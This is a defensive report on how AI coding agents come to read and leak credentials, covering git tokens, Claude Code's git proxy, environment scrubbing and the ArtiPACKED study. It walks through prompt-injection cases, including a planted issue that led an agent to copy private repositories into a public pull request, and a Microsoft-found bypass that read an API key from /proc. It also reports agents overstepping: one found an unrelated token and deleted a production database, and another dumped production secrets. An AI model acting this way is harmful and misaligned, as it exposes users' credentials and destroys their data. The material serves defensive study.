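# Credential exposure in the workspaces of AI coding agents

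## What credentials a coding workspace holds and how an agent comes to read them

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Its workspace is the set of files, processes, environment and network connections it can reach. The workspace may be a folder on a developer's laptop, a container, or a CI runner, which is the machine that runs a repository's automated tests, builds and releases. Developers also use services outside the workspace to push code to a host such as GitHub, download private packages, query a database and deploy to a cloud account. Each of these services requires a credential (or secret), such as a password, key or token, to prove that a request is allowed. The credential is usually stored somewhere in the workspace where programs can read it.

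*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials a workspace usually holds: an SSH key for logging in to servers and code hosts, a GitHub personal access token, a saved profile for a cloud provider's command-line tool, and a configuration file containing a token for the npm package registry. Project environment files, often named `.env`, also contain database passwords and API keys. Developers put these values there for their own programs, and the agent gets access to them too.

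### What the agent does, and with whose rights

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* goes through a small job, fixing the failing tests in one file, turn by turn. The model first requests a command that runs the test suite. The harness, which is the program around the model, runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests two files and receives their contents. It edits one of them and has the tests run again, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message with no further requests. The harness does all the reading and writing on disk at the model's request, and the resulting text goes into the context window, which is the text a model receives at one step.

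Suppose one of those failing tests had printed the address of its database, including the password. The agent would have received the password along with the three failures, although nobody had asked for it, and the password would normally have stayed in the context window for the rest of the job. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists conversation history, file contents and command output among the window's contents, which Claude Code summarizes only as the window fills up.

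Running an agent can create further copies of a credential. Claude Code runs on the user's machine but, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains, sends data over the network to the model. It also writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on disk, which it deletes after 30 days by default. Anthropic warns that a credential printed by a command ends up in this transcript, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had 379 MB of these transcripts on his machine. Codex can save session transcripts too, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* advises users to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive.

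An operating system grants rights to accounts, and when a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent's commands run under the developer's account. Without further measures, the system treats them like commands the developer typed, so the agent can read whatever the developer can. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a CI runner, the agent gets the files and variables that the job's configuration supplies. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states the general rule that code generated by an agent can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

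Vendors limit what an agent can do in two main ways, permission rules and sandboxes. Permission rules make the harness ask the user, or a second model acting as a classifier, before it carries out certain requests. They control whether a command starts, but Anthropic notes that a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can. A sandbox is a limit that the operating system enforces on a command while it runs. Codex applies one by default on a developer's machine, blocking network access and confining writes to the workspace. Claude Code's shell sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, according to Anthropic, commands inside it can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, until somebody adds rules against that. Written instructions are weaker than either, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a line telling the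 agent not to read secrets as "a preference, not enforcement".

A human developer has the same rights and files, but Ganesan gives three reasons why this access is worse when an agent has it: agents read untrusted text as part of their work, they start other programs whose behaviour their own safeguards do not monitor, and they act at machine speed without a person checking each step.

### Bearer tokens, scope and lifetime

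How much harm a stray credential can do depends on who can use it, for what, and for how long.

Many of the credentials in a workspace are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Someone who copies a GitHub personal access token to another computer, for example, can normally use it there just as its owner would. An SSH key instead signs a challenge, but a thief who copies an unprotected key file gets much the same access. Binding a token to a private key that the client must also use makes the token useless on its own. Ganesan proposes keeping such keys in secure hardware but has not yet built a full implementation.

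A credential's scope is the set of resources and actions it permits. In OpenAI's hosted agent service, for example, the program that executes an agent's commands holds an "environment key", which can only connect an execution environment to the service. Code written by the agent can read this key. OpenAI tells developers to keep the application key, which can open sessions and run models, outside the environment.

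A credential's lifetime is the time between its issue and its expiry or revocation. A one-hour token that gets into a log at noon has expired by evening, whereas a token without an expiry date still works a year later unless somebody revokes it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the virtual machine holds a short-lived credential that works only for that session.

### Four stages of exposure

When people say that an agent "leaked" a secret, such as a production database password in a project's environment file, they may mean that the secret was present in the workspace, that the agent could read it, that it entered the context window, or that it was sent to someone who should not have it.

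Whether an agent can read a password stored in a workspace file depends on the tools it can use. Claude Code's sandbox lets a user mark the file as denied, so that it stays on disk but shell commands cannot open it. On Linux, the user can instead mask the password so that shell commands read a placeholder. Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to deny, so these settings protect only what the user names. They also apply only to shell commands. The agent's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox under its own permission rules, so it may still be able to read a password that shell commands cannot.

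A password enters the context window when its characters appear in text sent to the model. An agent can use a credential without this happening. When it pushes code, for example, git can take the token from its own storage, and the model only needs to receive git's report that the push succeeded. Secrets tend to enter the window because the agent reads a whole file to get one setting, or because a program prints more than it should. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, a 2026 empirical study of agent add-ons, identifies printed output as a channel that existing secret detectors do not cover, because they were built to find strings in source code.

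Network limits close some of the routes by which a password can leave a workspace. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits, because a compromised agent with an open network could send away SSH keys. But a password can still leave through a permitted host, for example in a public pull request or a shared build log. Checking what the agent writes to its user is not enough either. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) contains 146 test tasks for leaks that can happen even when the model has correctly masked the credential in its visible reply, through channels such as tool call arguments, an unredacted log file, the agent's persistent memory and outgoing messages.

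With a hosted model, a password that enters the context window has already been sent to another company. The user has presumably agreed to send that company source code, so this is not the same as publishing the password, but it does create copies outside the place where the password belonged. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* tells users to revoke a credential immediately if it reaches a transcript, commit or log. That seems right for a production password, since it is hard to find out afterwards who has read the copies.

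### Four causes of a leak or misuse

Some leaks involve no attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* includes a group of tasks in which an agent has read live credentials during earlier work. The user then asks for a new file that gives the database host and API endpoint, and the agent copies the live values into it because they are still in its context. If somebody commits or shares the file, the credentials go with it. Another agent that starts later in the same workspace can also read the values from a shared memory file, with nothing to show that they belonged to a different task. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar mistake during a routine code review.

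In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a file, issue or web page that the model treats as an instruction, although the attacker has no authority to give one. This works because the user's request, the project's files and command output all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Anthropic gives the example of a README, a repository's introductory document, containing unusual instructions that the agent might incorporate into its actions in ways the operator did not anticipate. The injected text can cause only actions that the agent's permissions allow. In a 2025 case that Ganesan summarises, an attacker planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. An agent that read the issue then opened private repositories and copied what it found into a public pull request. It could do so because a single token gave access to all the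 repositories the user could access. In 2026, a crafted pull-request title hijacked several coding agents on CI runners, and repository secrets leaked through the code host itself. Anthropic designs its models to resist such text, but says that no system is completely immune.

Malicious code in a dependency, a package of other people's code that a project installs, can steal credentials without using a model. An install script typically runs with the rights of the account that installs the package, so it can read files and variables and send them out directly, without the credentials entering the context window. Ganesan treats the two attackers separately because one who controls text can only steer what the agent requests, while code running on the same machine under the same account can act directly. The 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, combined the two methods. Malicious versions of the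 package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines and used AI command-line tools already installed there to search for secrets.

Add-ons for agents, often called skills, carry a similar risk because they can bundle scripts with their instructions. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe a July 2026 campaign, first reported by the security firm Zenity Labs, that targeted cloud tokens, package-manager credentials and project environment files. They add that a script that reads environment variables leaves no trace of file access, which makes the theft harder to detect.

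An agent can also find and use a credential that nobody gave it for the task. According to founder Jer Crane, this happened in 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. The agent looked for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting platform Railway, as Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* recounts. The volume held the production database and its backups. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, and he said Railway had not warned him that it carried authority over the platform's entire API.

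Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also describes a token that was intended for a limited function but granted broad permissions, though both articles rest largely on Crane's account. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, while Financial Express says that Crane later confirmed the recovery. Both articles emphasize the explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, which is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can give a plausible account of its reasons whether or not the account is true. The harm came from a use of the token that nobody had approved. The token went only to Railway, the service that had issued it, so a search for leaked secrets would have found nothing wrong.

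### Two families of defence

Redaction can limit the damage from exposed credentials by masking them in text before anyone shows, stores or sends it. A secret scanner finds them by searching files or text for strings that look like credentials. A team can add redaction without changing how it issues credentials, and can apply it before a commit, to a build log, or to command output before it reaches the model. When a user agrees to share a session transcript with Anthropic, Claude Code masks known patterns of API keys and tokens before the upload but sends source code and other file contents unchanged. Redaction works only if the scanner recognises the string and examines the channel through which it passes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted programming, points out that repository scanners examine stored files, whereas an agent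 may leak a secret in output that nobody saves.

The other approach is to limit what there is to find. Minimal mounting gives the workspace only the files, variables and credentials that the task requires. Even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials, so Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the agent needs. If the task requires a credential, a narrow scope and a short lifetime limit what anyone who finds it can do and for how long. A per-task credential has both, since it is issued with only the permissions that one task needs and stops working when the task ends. A credential proxy, a service outside the workspace that adds the real credential to approved outgoing requests, can keep that credential out of the workspace altogether. These measures require somebody to work out beforehand what the task needs, and the service that the credential gives access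 to has to offer credentials with a scope that narrow.

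## Git remotes: tokens stored with a cloned repository, and Claude Code's git proxy

Git is the program most developers use to record versions of their code. Cloning a project copies its files and their history from a host such as GitHub into a local folder. Git saves the address it copied from as a "remote" and uses it to fetch other people's changes and push the developer's own. Pushing to GitHub requires a login, and so does cloning a private repository. A coding agent that works on private code therefore needs a login at the start of its task, and often again at the end, when it pushes a branch for review.

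### Where git keeps a login

Git accepts logins in several forms. Some let an agent read the secret value, while others normally let the agent use the secret without reading it.

| Where the login is | Example with dummy values | Can the agent read the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote address in `.git/config` | `https://user:DUMMY_TOKEN@github.com/example/shop.git` | Yes |
| Authorization header in git's configuration | `AUTHORIZATION: basic RFVNTVk=` | Yes, after decoding |
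| URL-rewriting rule | Replace `https://github.com/` with `https://user:DUMMY_TOKEN@github.com/` | Yes, if the new address contains a token |
| Credential helper with a plaintext store | `https://user:DUMMY_TOKEN@github.com` in a file in the home directory | Yes |
| Credential helper with a system keychain | `helper = osxkeychain` | Not from a file, but the helper may supply it on request |
| Forwarded SSH agent | `SSH_AUTH_SOCK=/tmp/dummy.sock` | No, it can only use the key |

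In the simplest case, the token is part of the remote's address. Git saves the address unchanged, token included, in `.git/config`, a text file in the project folder. An agent can come across the token without looking for secrets, because the ordinary command for listing a repository's remotes, `git remote -v`, prints the whole address, and the token then enters the context window.

Git can also log in by adding an authorization header to each request it sends. The header contains the token in base64, which an agent can decode easily because it requires no key. A secret scanner that looks only for a GitHub token's opening letters will miss the encoded form.

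A rewriting rule makes git replace the start of a repository's address with different text. Developers often put these rules in the configuration file for their whole account, so a project's `.git/config` can contain no token while a rule in the home directory adds one to every GitHub address. A rule doesn't have to contain a secret. Anthropic suggests that operators who must put a credential in a shared machine image combine a rule with an SSH key that works for only one repository.

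A credential helper is a program that git calls when it needs a username and password. The `store` helper that comes with git keeps them in a plaintext file. Other helpers use the operating system's keychain, so an agent that reads files will not find the token there, and a normal push does not show it to the model. But a helper returns the credentials to the program that calls it, so a command that the agent runs under the developer's account can usually get the token too, unless the keychain requires the user's confirmation.

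An SSH agent is a program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds private keys in memory and signs login challenges with them. Forwarding makes it available on a remote machine through the developer's SSH connection. A coding agent on that machine can then log in to GitHub as the developer while the connection is open, but it cannot copy the key and use it afterwards.

Anthropic warns operators that Claude can use any GitHub credential a session can read, with all the access that credential grants. An agent can also use some credentials it cannot read to clone a private repository or push bad code. Hiding a credential's value prevents someone from copying it and using it elsewhere, but limiting what the agent can do with it during the task requires a narrower scope.

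### A token written for the clone step

If a setup script clones a repository with a token in the address, the token stays in `.git/config` until somebody removes it or deletes the folder, and it may remain valid for months after that. Cloning may take only a few seconds, but the token can stay in the file throughout an agent's task, which can take hours.

GitHub's own cloning tool, `actions/checkout`, also keeps the login after the clone, though for a shorter time. It is commonly the first step of a job in GitHub Actions, the company's service for running tests, builds and releases on CI runners. GitHub issues a temporary token for each job, called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the checkout step logs in with it. The `persist-credentials` setting, on by default, leaves the token in git's configuration so that later steps can fetch and push without their own login. The action removes the token in a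 cleanup step at the end of the job.

Suppose a coding agent runs as the third step of such a job to review a change and write a comment. It doesn't need to push anything, but it has access to a token for the repository the whole time. What the token allows depends on the permissions set in the workflow, the file that defines the jobs.

### What ArtiPACKED found in 2024

In August 2024, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *ArtiPACKED*, a study of the consequences of this default. It concerns build artifacts, which are files that a workflow saves for later use, such as test reports or compiled programs. GitHub keeps them for up to 90 days, and anyone can download those of a public project. A Unit 42 researcher collected artifacts from popular open-source projects, scanned them for secrets, and found working tokens for several cloud services, as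 well as many tokens for GitHub itself.

The GitHub tokens were in saved artifacts, not in the projects' published code. Many maintainers had saved their entire checkout folder as an artifact, including the hidden `.git` folder, where the checkout step had left the token by default. The researcher suspected that most users did not know about this default and needed only a simple clone.

At first the leaked `GITHUB_TOKEN` values were useless because GitHub released artifacts only after the whole workflow had finished, and by then the token had expired. Version 4 of the artifact feature removed this protection by allowing downloads while a workflow was still running. The researcher's first attempts still failed because the upload was usually a job's last step, and the token expired about two seconds before the researcher could use it. In Clair, an open-source project owned by Red Hat, more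 steps followed the upload. This gave the researcher, who had no rights in the project, time to create a branch, which requires the same write permission as pushing code.

The researcher then used a faster method to compromise dozens of projects, including Google's `firebase-js-sdk`, which 1.6 million public projects use directly, by GitHub's count. The artifacts also leaked a second token, which GitHub's own actions use to manage artifacts and caches. This token lasted about six hours, long enough for the researcher to replace a project's artifact with another file without having to win a race.

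For a while, the token's short lifetime stopped the attack, but only because artifacts became available late. GitHub then made them available sooner for convenience. The token's scope was also often too wide. Most of the workflows the researcher considered for a first attempt gave it write access to the repository's contents. With a read-only token, the researcher could not have created a branch, however fast the download.

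All the projects the researcher contacted fixed their workflows. GitHub classed the report as "informational" and left it to users to secure what they upload.

### What has changed since

The `upload-artifact` step now omits hidden files by default, which keeps the `.git` folder out of artifacts. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, says the change came in version 4.4, and in version 3.2 of the older series. A workflow can still leak the folder if it is set to include hidden files and uploads everything.

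In version 6 of `actions/checkout`, released in late 2025, GitHub also moved the token to a separate file in the runner's temporary directory. The code change, *Persist creds to a separate file*, leaves only a pointer in `.git/config`, an `includeIf` entry that makes git load the other file when it works in this repository. Later git commands still work, and users do not have to edit their workflows. A version of the action for Forgejo, a code host that organisations can run themselves, also uses the runner's temporary directory. Its change, *Use git-credential-store instead of .extraheader*, replaces the authorization header with a file for git's plaintext credential helper.

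Moving the token helps prevent the mistake described in ArtiPACKED, because uploading the project folder no longer uploads the token. It also makes accidental exposure by an agent less likely, since an agent that opens `.git/config` to check a setting now finds a file path instead of the token. But the agent's commands normally run under the same account as git, so they can also follow that path and read the token, and a prompt injection could direct the agent to do so. sisaku-security's *Artipacked Rule*, a check for workflow files, rates the combination of a persisted token and a broad upload as high severity before version 6 and medium from version 6 on, which seems about right.

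Setting `persist-credentials` to false limits the agent's access more directly, because the checkout step then leaves no token behind for git. A workflow that has to push the agent's changes can supply a login to a later step, preferably in a separate job on a fresh runner. In the same job, that step would run git in a folder where the agent could already have changed files, including git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically during operations such as a push.

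### A login borrowed from an open editor

In February 2026, Gabriel Huang found that a login on a developer's own machine can also reach an agent through another program. His *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes a test with OpenClaw, an agent he ran continuously on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and instructed over WhatsApp. He had given it a GitHub token for only the repository it was supposed to work on.

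Huang also used VS Code on his own computer to work on the Raspberry Pi over SSH. He had turned off SSH agent forwarding and expected OpenClaw to have no GitHub access beyond its token. From VS Code, he started a background program on the Pi inside tmux, which keeps a terminal session running after the user disconnects. He then closed the VS Code connection and asked OpenClaw to restart the program in that session, which it did.

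Next Huang asked the agent to clone an unrelated private repository from the same tmux session. The attempt failed, and Git's error message showed that it had tried to reach a VS Code socket (a local connection point between programs) and received no response. Later he reconnected VS Code to the Pi and repeated the request without changing the agent's token or settings. This time the agent cloned the repository and listed its files.

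The variable that would have pointed to a forwarded SSH agent was empty, so SSH forwarding was not the cause. Huang attributes the access to a git credential helper that VS Code, while connected, provides through the socket, and says any process under his account on the Pi could use it. He also writes that the helper was there because he had signed in to GitHub Copilot. The evidence for this last claim is weaker, because the test compared an open connection with a closed one, but not a Copilot login with no login. The test was also a single demonstration on one machine, although the error message and the successful second attempt fit his explanation of the socket well.

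The agent's own token had a narrow scope, but that did not limit the agent once a broader login was also available. Anyone checking the agent's permissions while VS Code was closed would have found nothing wrong. The agent lost the broader access when the connection closed, but any files it had already cloned would have stayed on the Pi.

Huang suggests signing out of Copilot on machines where agents run, or keeping agents and development work on separate machines. Separate machines seem the better choice, because he expects the same problem with other tools that let other programs use a login, such as cloud providers' command-line programs. He notes that opening a new VS Code window for each connection is not a full solution, since the socket still exists while he is connected.

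### How Claude Code's git proxy works

Claude Code on the web runs an agent in a virtual machine, usually one that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced it with a git proxy, a service outside the virtual machine that handles all traffic between git and GitHub. The user's GitHub token and commit-signing keys stay outside the machine. The same kind of credential proxy works for other services.

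For example, a user who has connected a GitHub account might ask for a bug fix in a private repository called `example/shop`. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token encrypted on its own servers. When the session starts, git inside the virtual machine contacts the proxy with a limited credential made for this purpose. The proxy checks the credential, replaces it with the GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub, which returns the code.

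The agent can now edit files and commit its changes without logging in, since commits are local. When it runs `git push`, git sends the limited credential again. The proxy checks this credential and what the push would change, and attaches the GitHub token only if both are acceptable. GitHub then applies its own rules to the push, as if the user had sent it.

In the original design, the proxy also blocked pushes to any branch other than the one configured for the session. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described a limit on pushes to the session's current working branch. Anthropic now writes that the proxy does not restrict which branches a push can update, and refers users to GitHub's branch protection rules and rulesets. The proxy still rejects attempts to delete branches or push tags, which many projects use to mark releases.

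This change makes the settings on GitHub much more important. Under the first design, a hijacked agent could push bad commits only to its own working branch. Now it may be able to push them straight to the main branch, if the user has permission and the repository has no rule against it. GitHub's branch rules also apply to pushes from outside the proxy, but somebody has to set them up for each repository or organisation. If the rules exempt administrators, they may also exempt an administrator's agent, because its pushes carry the administrator's token.

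The proxy also handles requests to GitHub's API, which agents use to read issues or comment on pull requests. The virtual machine holds the text `proxy-injected` where a GitHub token would normally be, and the proxy substitutes the real login as requests leave the machine. It allows these requests only for repositories that the user has attached to the session. This restriction would have helped in the 2025 case in which an agent read a planted issue and then copied private repositories into a public pull request, if the private repositories were not attached to the same session.

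The proxy rejects all requests to GraphQL, one of GitHub's two programming interfaces, so familiar commands such as `gh pr` do not work. Scripts that need a real token also fail. A user can make such a script work by setting a token as an environment variable, although `gh pr` still fails. The agent and anyone else who uses that environment can then read the token.

### What the git proxy prevents and what it leaves possible

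With the proxy, an agent that prints its entire git configuration does not reveal the user's GitHub token, and neither does malicious code that searches every file in the virtual machine. The limited credential may still leak, but GitHub would not accept it, so anyone who copied it would have to go through the proxy and its checks. This is stronger protection than moving the token to another file, as the newer checkout action does, because the token is not in the machine for any command to read. This description of the design comes from Anthropic, not from an independent test.

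The proxy checks who is pushing and what kind of change the push makes to the repository's branches, but it cannot check whether the code is good. An agent influenced by a prompt injection can push a commit that weakens a login check or adds a malicious dependency. Anthropic explains that in the permission mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude pushes a branch without stopping for approval. The user normally then reviews the changes and creates a pull request. This review protects the main branch only if the agent cannot push there directly and the reviewer reads the changes with some care.

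A push can also do harm before anyone reviews it. Many repositories run their tests as soon as a new branch arrives, which executes the agent's code on a CI runner that may hold other credentials. When a user turns on automatic fixing of pull requests, Claude may also reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account. Anthropic warns that these replies can trigger comment-activated automation, including tools that deploy infrastructure, and advises users to consider leaving the feature off in repositories where this could happen.

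Which repositories the login behind the proxy can access depends on how the user connected GitHub. If the user connected in the browser, a session can work in a private repository only if somebody has installed Anthropic's GitHub app there. The user can instead run `/web-setup`, which copies the token from GitHub's command-line tool to Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, sessions that the user starts can then access any repository that token can access. A token limited to a few repositories would therefore be safer, even though the agent never sees it.

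The command also warns users if their token lacks GitHub's `workflow` scope, because GitHub can then reject pushes that change workflow files. This restriction is useful for most coding tasks, since workflow files determine what runs on the CI runner and with which permissions. A user who does not need the agent to edit workflow files has good reason to ignore the warning. Disconnecting GitHub from the Claude account deletes Anthropic's copy of the token, but the token remains valid until the user revokes it on GitHub.

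The proxy protects the GitHub login but not secrets inside the repository. If someone once committed a database password, the clone brings it into the virtual machine. A session can also start from an upload of the user's local repository, which normally includes the history of all branches. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves uncommitted changes to files such as `.env` out of the upload. On native Windows, Anthropic notes, it uploads uncommitted changes to every file that git tracks, whatever its name.

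Companies can also run these sessions on their own machines, where the git proxy is off unless the operator turns it on. Without the proxy, the operator has to supply git credentials. Anthropic recommends a short-lived token for each session, which the operator's own script can issue. But the first clone happens before that script runs, so it needs credentials from another source. If the operator puts a token with broad access in the machine image for this purpose, every session that uses the image gets that token, no matter who started the session.

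With the proxy on, repositories on github.com no longer need such a token. The proxy doesn't supply a login for private submodules or dependencies in repositories outside the session, so users have to add those repositories when they start the session. The operator must also remove any other GitHub login that the session can read, such as a token in the runner's environment. If one is left, Claude uses it to reach GitHub directly, bypassing the proxy's checks.

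## Environment variables: an assistant that read too much, and a gap in Claude Code's GitHub Action

A GitHub token left in a runner's environment lets Claude bypass the git proxy. The environment is a list of named text values, such as `HOME=/home/dev`, that a process (a running program) receives when it starts. Developers use these environment variables for settings that differ between machines, including credentials. A program can then log in to a database without having the password in its source code.

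### How a variable reaches an agent's commands

When one process starts another, the new process normally gets a copy of the first one's environment. Suppose a developer's shell startup file sets `DATABASE_URL` to an address that contains a password, perhaps in a line added a year ago for a different project. Every new terminal reads that file. If the developer starts Claude Code in a terminal, Claude Code gets a copy of the variable, and so do the shell it starts to run the current project's tests and the test program itself.

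Each copy is independent, so if the developer unsets the variable in the terminal, an agent that is already running keeps its copy.

A program can pass on a shorter list, but only if its developers write code to do so. Until Anthropic changed this in May 2026, commands that Claude Code ran inherited the variables for its telemetry, the usage data it can send to a monitoring server. An application that a developer tested through the agent could therefore send its own data to Claude Code's telemetry address. The mistake was fairly harmless, but commands inherit a cloud key stored in an environment variable in the same way.

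Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that Claude Code also adds variables that users list in a settings file to its process environment. Teams check one of these files, `.claude/settings.json`, into source control, so a key in it goes to everyone who clones the project. Deleting the key from the file does not remove it from a running session, so anyone who finds a production key there should revoke it and restart the session.

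Many projects keep their variables in a `.env` file, a plaintext file in the project folder with one name and value per line. When the program starts, a library reads the file and adds the values to the program's environment. Developers usually tell git to ignore the file, which keeps it out of commits but doesn't stop other programs on the machine from reading it. Secrets stored this way are often bundled together, as Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* points out, so a program that opens the file for one secret gets them all.

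Programs running under the same account can usually read each other's credentials, even those that exist only in a process's environment. On Linux, the `/proc` directory includes a file for each running process that contains the environment it started with, and other processes belonging to the same user can normally read that file unless an administrator has restricted access. Removing a variable from a command's environment therefore may not keep the command from reading it, because the command might still be able to get it from the process that started it.

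Programs often print or save their whole environment to help with debugging, which can expose secrets without anyone looking for them. Luke Marshall of the security company Truffle Security describes a test in the public project `openconnect/ocserv` that wrote every environment variable on the CI runner to a temporary file. The project's configuration then published that file, which contained a working token, as a downloadable artifact. GitLab, which ran the job, masks secrets in job logs but not in artifacts.

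### An assistant that needed one GitLab token

The first section mentioned an agent that leaked passwords during a code review after a configuration file went missing. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* gives more detail, based on sessions observed by AI Scout, a monitoring product from the security company NordLayer.

A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment configuration file. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in 10 separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service.

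When the assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project that did not have the file, it listed all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords and credentials. It then told the user that it had leaked secrets into the session's tool output and recommended replacing those secrets.

The assistant had a legitimate reason to retrieve the GitLab token. It read the other credentials because they were in the same file, and it did so repeatedly because the instruction was part of the project. A new session normally starts without the previous conversation, so a warning in one session would have had little effect on the next, while changing the project's instructions would have helped in every session. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer says that engineers frequently tell assistants to retrieve credentials directly, and that assistants can repeat this in later tasks without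 anyone noticing.

Forbidding the assistant to open the file might not have stopped it from exposing credentials. When the file was missing, the assistant looked for the token elsewhere and exposed other credentials. The agent at PocketOS also looked for another token when its own credential did not work. A rule against reading a file therefore works best if the agent has another way to do the job.

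Here, a short script could have used the token to fetch the proposed changes from GitLab and printed only those changes, which would have kept the token out of the context window. If the script ran under the same account, the assistant could still have found the token by searching for it, so the token should also have been read-only and limited to the one project. The code review didn't require the production passwords, so they should not have been on the machine.

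NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories, and TechRadar's article names neither the company nor the assistant. A single incident chosen by a vendor also cannot show how common the problem is. But each step is ordinary behaviour for a coding agent, and the case does not depend on any unusual flaw. TechRadar's account gives no sign that an outsider obtained the credentials. To be safe, the company would still have had to replace every credential in the file and in the computer's environment, although the task required only one token.

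### The file-reading tool that scrubbing missed

Environment scrubbing means removing credentials from the environment before a command starts. If the assistant's commands had run in a scrubbed environment, listing the variables would have revealed no secrets.

Anthropic's GitHub Action runs Claude Code on a CI runner, for example to label a new issue or review a pull request. By default, only people with write access to the repository can trigger it, but a project can let others trigger it too. In March 2026, Anthropic made scrubbing automatic for projects that do this. Claude Code removed Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment of every process it started, but kept them in its own because it needs the API key to call the model. Anthropic was worried that a malicious issue could trick Claude into running a shell command that leaked the project's Anthropic API key.

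In June 2026, Microsoft published a way around this protection. In this setup, each shell command ran in a new process with a scrubbed environment. The file-reading tool works outside the sandbox and doesn't start a new process, so Claude Code opens the file itself, with its own permissions. On Linux, it could open the file in `/proc` that contains its own environment, including the API key.

The researchers tested this in a lab with scrubbing on. They used a prompt injection that an outsider could put in an issue or comment, and Claude opened the file with the file-reading tool. The key came back as ordinary file contents and entered the context window. The injected text also got past the model's tendency to refuse to reveal credentials. GitHub's secret scanner missed the key because it had been slightly altered and no longer matched the pattern the scanner looks for.

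How the key could then leave the runner depends on the workflow. Claude might be able to make web requests or comment on the issue, and some workflows print its full output to a log. In a public repository, an attacker can read the workflow file beforehand to see which of these routes are available.

Microsoft reported the problem to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks the file-reading tool from opening some files in `/proc`. Microsoft reports no actual theft through this gap. Its team started looking because it had seen prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, an attacker wrote an issue that looked like a feature request but was meant to make an agent add hidden code to a documentation site. The code would have stolen visitors' session tokens if a maintainer had merged the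 change. Microsoft believes the attacker was using a copy of a well-known project to find out which injection texts worked.

The researchers first let an AI model investigate a running copy of the action for an hour, but it did not find the gap. They found it after giving the model the source code and directing its work themselves. This is only one attempt, but it is consistent with a flaw that is hard to notice by running the action, since scrubbing worked as intended within the shell. A team that tested its own setup by having Claude print the environment from a shell command would have seen no API key and might reasonably have concluded that the key was safe.

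### What scrubbing has to cover

Scrubbing protects a credential only if it covers every tool the agent can use, including those that run inside the agent's own process. It must also stop commands from reading the credential out of another process.

Claude Code now scrubs more than it did in March. According to Anthropic, it also removes other variables it recognises as credentials, and credentials embedded in package registry addresses. On Linux, scrubbing also gives shell commands a separate view of running processes, so they cannot use `/proc` to read the environment of processes outside that view. This also prevents commands from listing or stopping those processes.

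The fix for the file-reading tool is narrower, because it blocks certain files and leaves the key in Claude Code's own environment. Any other tool that runs inside the same process needs the same restriction, and this is easy to get wrong. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that files a user had denied in the settings, such as `.env`, would be "completely invisible to Claude Code". Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026) lists an August 2026 fix for two search tools that could search a denied file if the search went through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). The same release fixed a bug that let the file tools follow a link that somebody had swapped after the permission check. These bugs are separate from the one Microsoft found, but they also meant that a restriction that worked in one place could fail in another.

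Having fewer tools makes this easier to manage. In August 2026, Anthropic also added a restricted mode that removes Claude Code's built-in tools for running commands and fetching web pages unless the user asks for them. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.248 Major Updates* (2026), the mode also ignores the user's and project's configuration files and confines file tools to the working directory. The directory limit should keep the file-reading tool out of `/proc`. The mode would suit a job that only reviews code, but not one that has to run tests.

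The GitHub Action turns on scrubbing automatically only when a workflow accepts requests from people without write access. Other workflows may need it too. For example, a maintainer could ask Claude to look into a bug that a stranger reported, and Claude would then read the stranger's text with the maintainer's permission. An operator can turn on scrubbing for these workflows by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. Scrubbing does not protect credentials in files, such as the GitHub token that the checkout step leaves on the runner by default.

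Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two". A workflow should never combine all three of these: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems through the agent's tools, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. Before the fix, a project could easily break this rule by accident. For example, it could set up a workflow to label issues and give it only one secret, the API key that Claude Code needs to run. The maintainers might have assumed that the agent's tools could not reach that key, but the file-reading tool could.

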